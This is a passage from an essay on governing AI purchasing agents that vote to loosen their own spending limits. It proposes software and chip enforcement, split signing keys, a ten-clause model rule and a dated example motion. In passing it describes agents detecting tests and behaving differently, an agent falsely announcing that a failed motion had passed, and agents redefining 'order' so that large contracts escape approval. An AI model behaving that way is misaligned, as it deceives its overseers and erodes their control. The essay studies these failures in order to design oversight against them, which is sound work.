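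Managers can give copies of the agents the same forged supplier record, with a date before the review in some copies' instructions and a date after it in others', and compare the answers. An employer can't run this comparison on the last day of a worker's probation. But if the agents recognise the exercise as a test, the comparison will be misleading, as the emissions tests of Volkswagen's cars were.

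### Rules on paper and rules in software

Any of these provisions could be only a sentence in the agents' instructions, or the ordering software could enforce it with a digital key that only the managers can use to change the limit.

| Event | Rule held only as text | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| The agents adopt a limit without approval | They may start using it at once | The $10,000 limit still applies |
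| Nobody notices that the term has ended | Agents may continue as before | The $10,000 limit returns |
| An agent announces that a failed motion passed | Other agents may believe it | Large orders still need approval |
| The agents change what counts as an "order" | Large contracts may escape approval | They may still escape if the software uses the new definition |
| Managers sign a motion without reading it | Agents get the higher limit | Agents get the higher limit |

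Software enforcement helps most in the first three cases. The third has already occurred in an experiment, when an agent in one of the simulated towns announced that a failed proposal had passed. Enforcement helps less in the last two cases because the software carries out bad decisions as reliably as good ones.

Chandra and colleagues propose building the enforcement into the chips an agent runs on. People decide at intervals whether to issue a signed licence, which the chip checks without contacting anyone. When the budget or the time runs out, the agent stops. The chip can record which model ran and how much computing power it used, but it can't detect whether the result was harmful. Similarly, the firm's software can confirm that an order was for $60,000 on 14 February, but not that the firm needed the packaging.

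One objection is that enforcement only moves the weakness to the humans who hold the keys, who can be lazy, afraid of a production stoppage or open to a bribe. Chandra and colleagues partly accept this, because in their design whoever holds the signing key has the real authority. They suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian.

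Dividing the signing key among several managers helps if they judge each change independently. Suppose each of five managers has a 10% chance of signing a harmful relaxation, and three signatures are needed to pass it. If the managers err independently, the chance that it passes is about 0.9%. If they all trust the same misleading summary, the chance could be close to 10%. Loosening oversight should require three signatures, but suspending a relaxation should require only one, so that a lost key or an absent manager can't keep a dangerous relaxation in force.

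People who gain from weak scrutiny should not hold the keys. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recommends that a board risk committee, internal auditors or an outside firm oversee the authority to design agents, rather than the technology department that builds and deploys them. Its author admits to a professional interest in holding the role that this recommendation would restrict. In the purchasing firm, the production director shouldn't hold one of the five keys, because faster orders make that person's results look better.

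Software doesn't remove human weakness, as the objection says, but a rule that exists only as text depends on the same managers and also on two hundred agents behaving well. Enforcing the rule in software leaves fewer ways for it to fail, and the firm can train, rotate and replace five managers more easily than it can discover a fault that all its agents share. But someone has to administer the software, and an administrator who can change the limit without the managers' keys has more power over it than all five of them.

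### A model rule

A rule for the purchasing firm could read as follows.

1. A majority of the voting agents may send any motion to the managers. The vote has no other effect.
2. A motion is a relaxation if it lowers any dimension of oversight compared with either the current rule or the original baseline. In case of doubt, it is a relaxation. Changes to the list of voting agents count as relaxations too.
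3. Each relaxation gets its own ballot, and no more than five may be in force at once.
4. A relaxation starts only when three of the five managers have read its exact text and the test results and signed it, and five full working days have then passed.
5. It ends after ninety days. The software then restores the baseline, and no queued order or supplier contract may carry the exemption further.
6. A renewal goes through the same steps and lasts no longer than ninety days. An auditor must report at least two weeks before the end of the term. The first renewal needs three signatures and later ones need four, including one from somebody who took no part in the original decision. There may be at most three renewals. A new motion with much the same effect counts as a renewal.
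7. While a relaxation is in force, the firm keeps five working approvers, rehearses full approvals in the first month and keeps the cost of going back below $50,000.
8. Any manager may suspend a relaxation immediately. In an emergency, a manager may also approve a single order. No emergency shortens a wait, removes a signature or postpones an end date.
9. Four managers may change the baseline, in a decision that does nothing else. Reviewers continue to sample orders at random afterwards.
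10. Only the firm's directors may change this rule, including this clause, or decide who holds the keys. The agents may send them proposals.

The numbers suit this invented firm, and another might need a longer wait or a lower cost cap. Clause 10 matters most, because without it the agents could vote away the other nine. It also lets the directors abolish the whole arrangement, and no clause can take that power from the firm's owners.

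### The $100,000 motion from filing to lapse

In this run, the managers approve the motion once, and a renewal fails narrowly.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | An agent files a motion to raise the limit from $10,000 to $100,000. The software can't clear it as harmless, so it is a relaxation. |
| Tuesday 5 January | The agents vote for it by 190 to 10. The limit stays at $10,000. |
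| 6 to 8 January | Testers show the agents 20 forged supplier records, and the agents accept one. |
| Tuesday 19 January | The insurer confirms that it will still cover fraud losses. |
| Wednesday 20 January | Four of the five managers sign. |
| Thursday 28 January | Five full working days have passed, and the $100,000 limit takes effect. |
| Tuesday 16 February | A surprise rehearsal starts. The approvers clear 120 orders a day for two days. |
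| Monday 22 March | The agents propose to count each delivery as a separate order. A replay finds a $90,000 contract that would escape approval, so this is another relaxation and gets its own ballot. |
| Tuesday 13 April | The auditor reports no problems in 60 sampled orders, but the agents have accepted three of 20 new forgeries. |
| Thursday 15 April | The agents vote for renewal by 188 to 12. |
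| Tuesday 20 April | On the last day for a renewal without a gap, two managers sign, two refuse and one is ill. |
| Monday 26 April | The agents warn of a backlog and ask for an emergency week. The rule doesn't allow it, so the managers schedule extra approval hours. |
| Wednesday 28 April | The $10,000 limit returns at midnight. The software sends every unplaced order above it to the approvers. |

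The evidence against renewal was weak. The increase from one accepted forgery to three could easily be due to chance. If the ill manager had been at work, the limit might have continued until 26 July. The firm may therefore have lost a useful exemption, worth perhaps $50,000 a quarter in faster orders. The agents can file the motion again in May, with better evidence about forgeries, and it would need three signatures as a first renewal.

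If the managers had instead wrongly signed every renewal, the exemption would have ended after 360 days, on 22 January 2028, unless four of them had openly changed the baseline.
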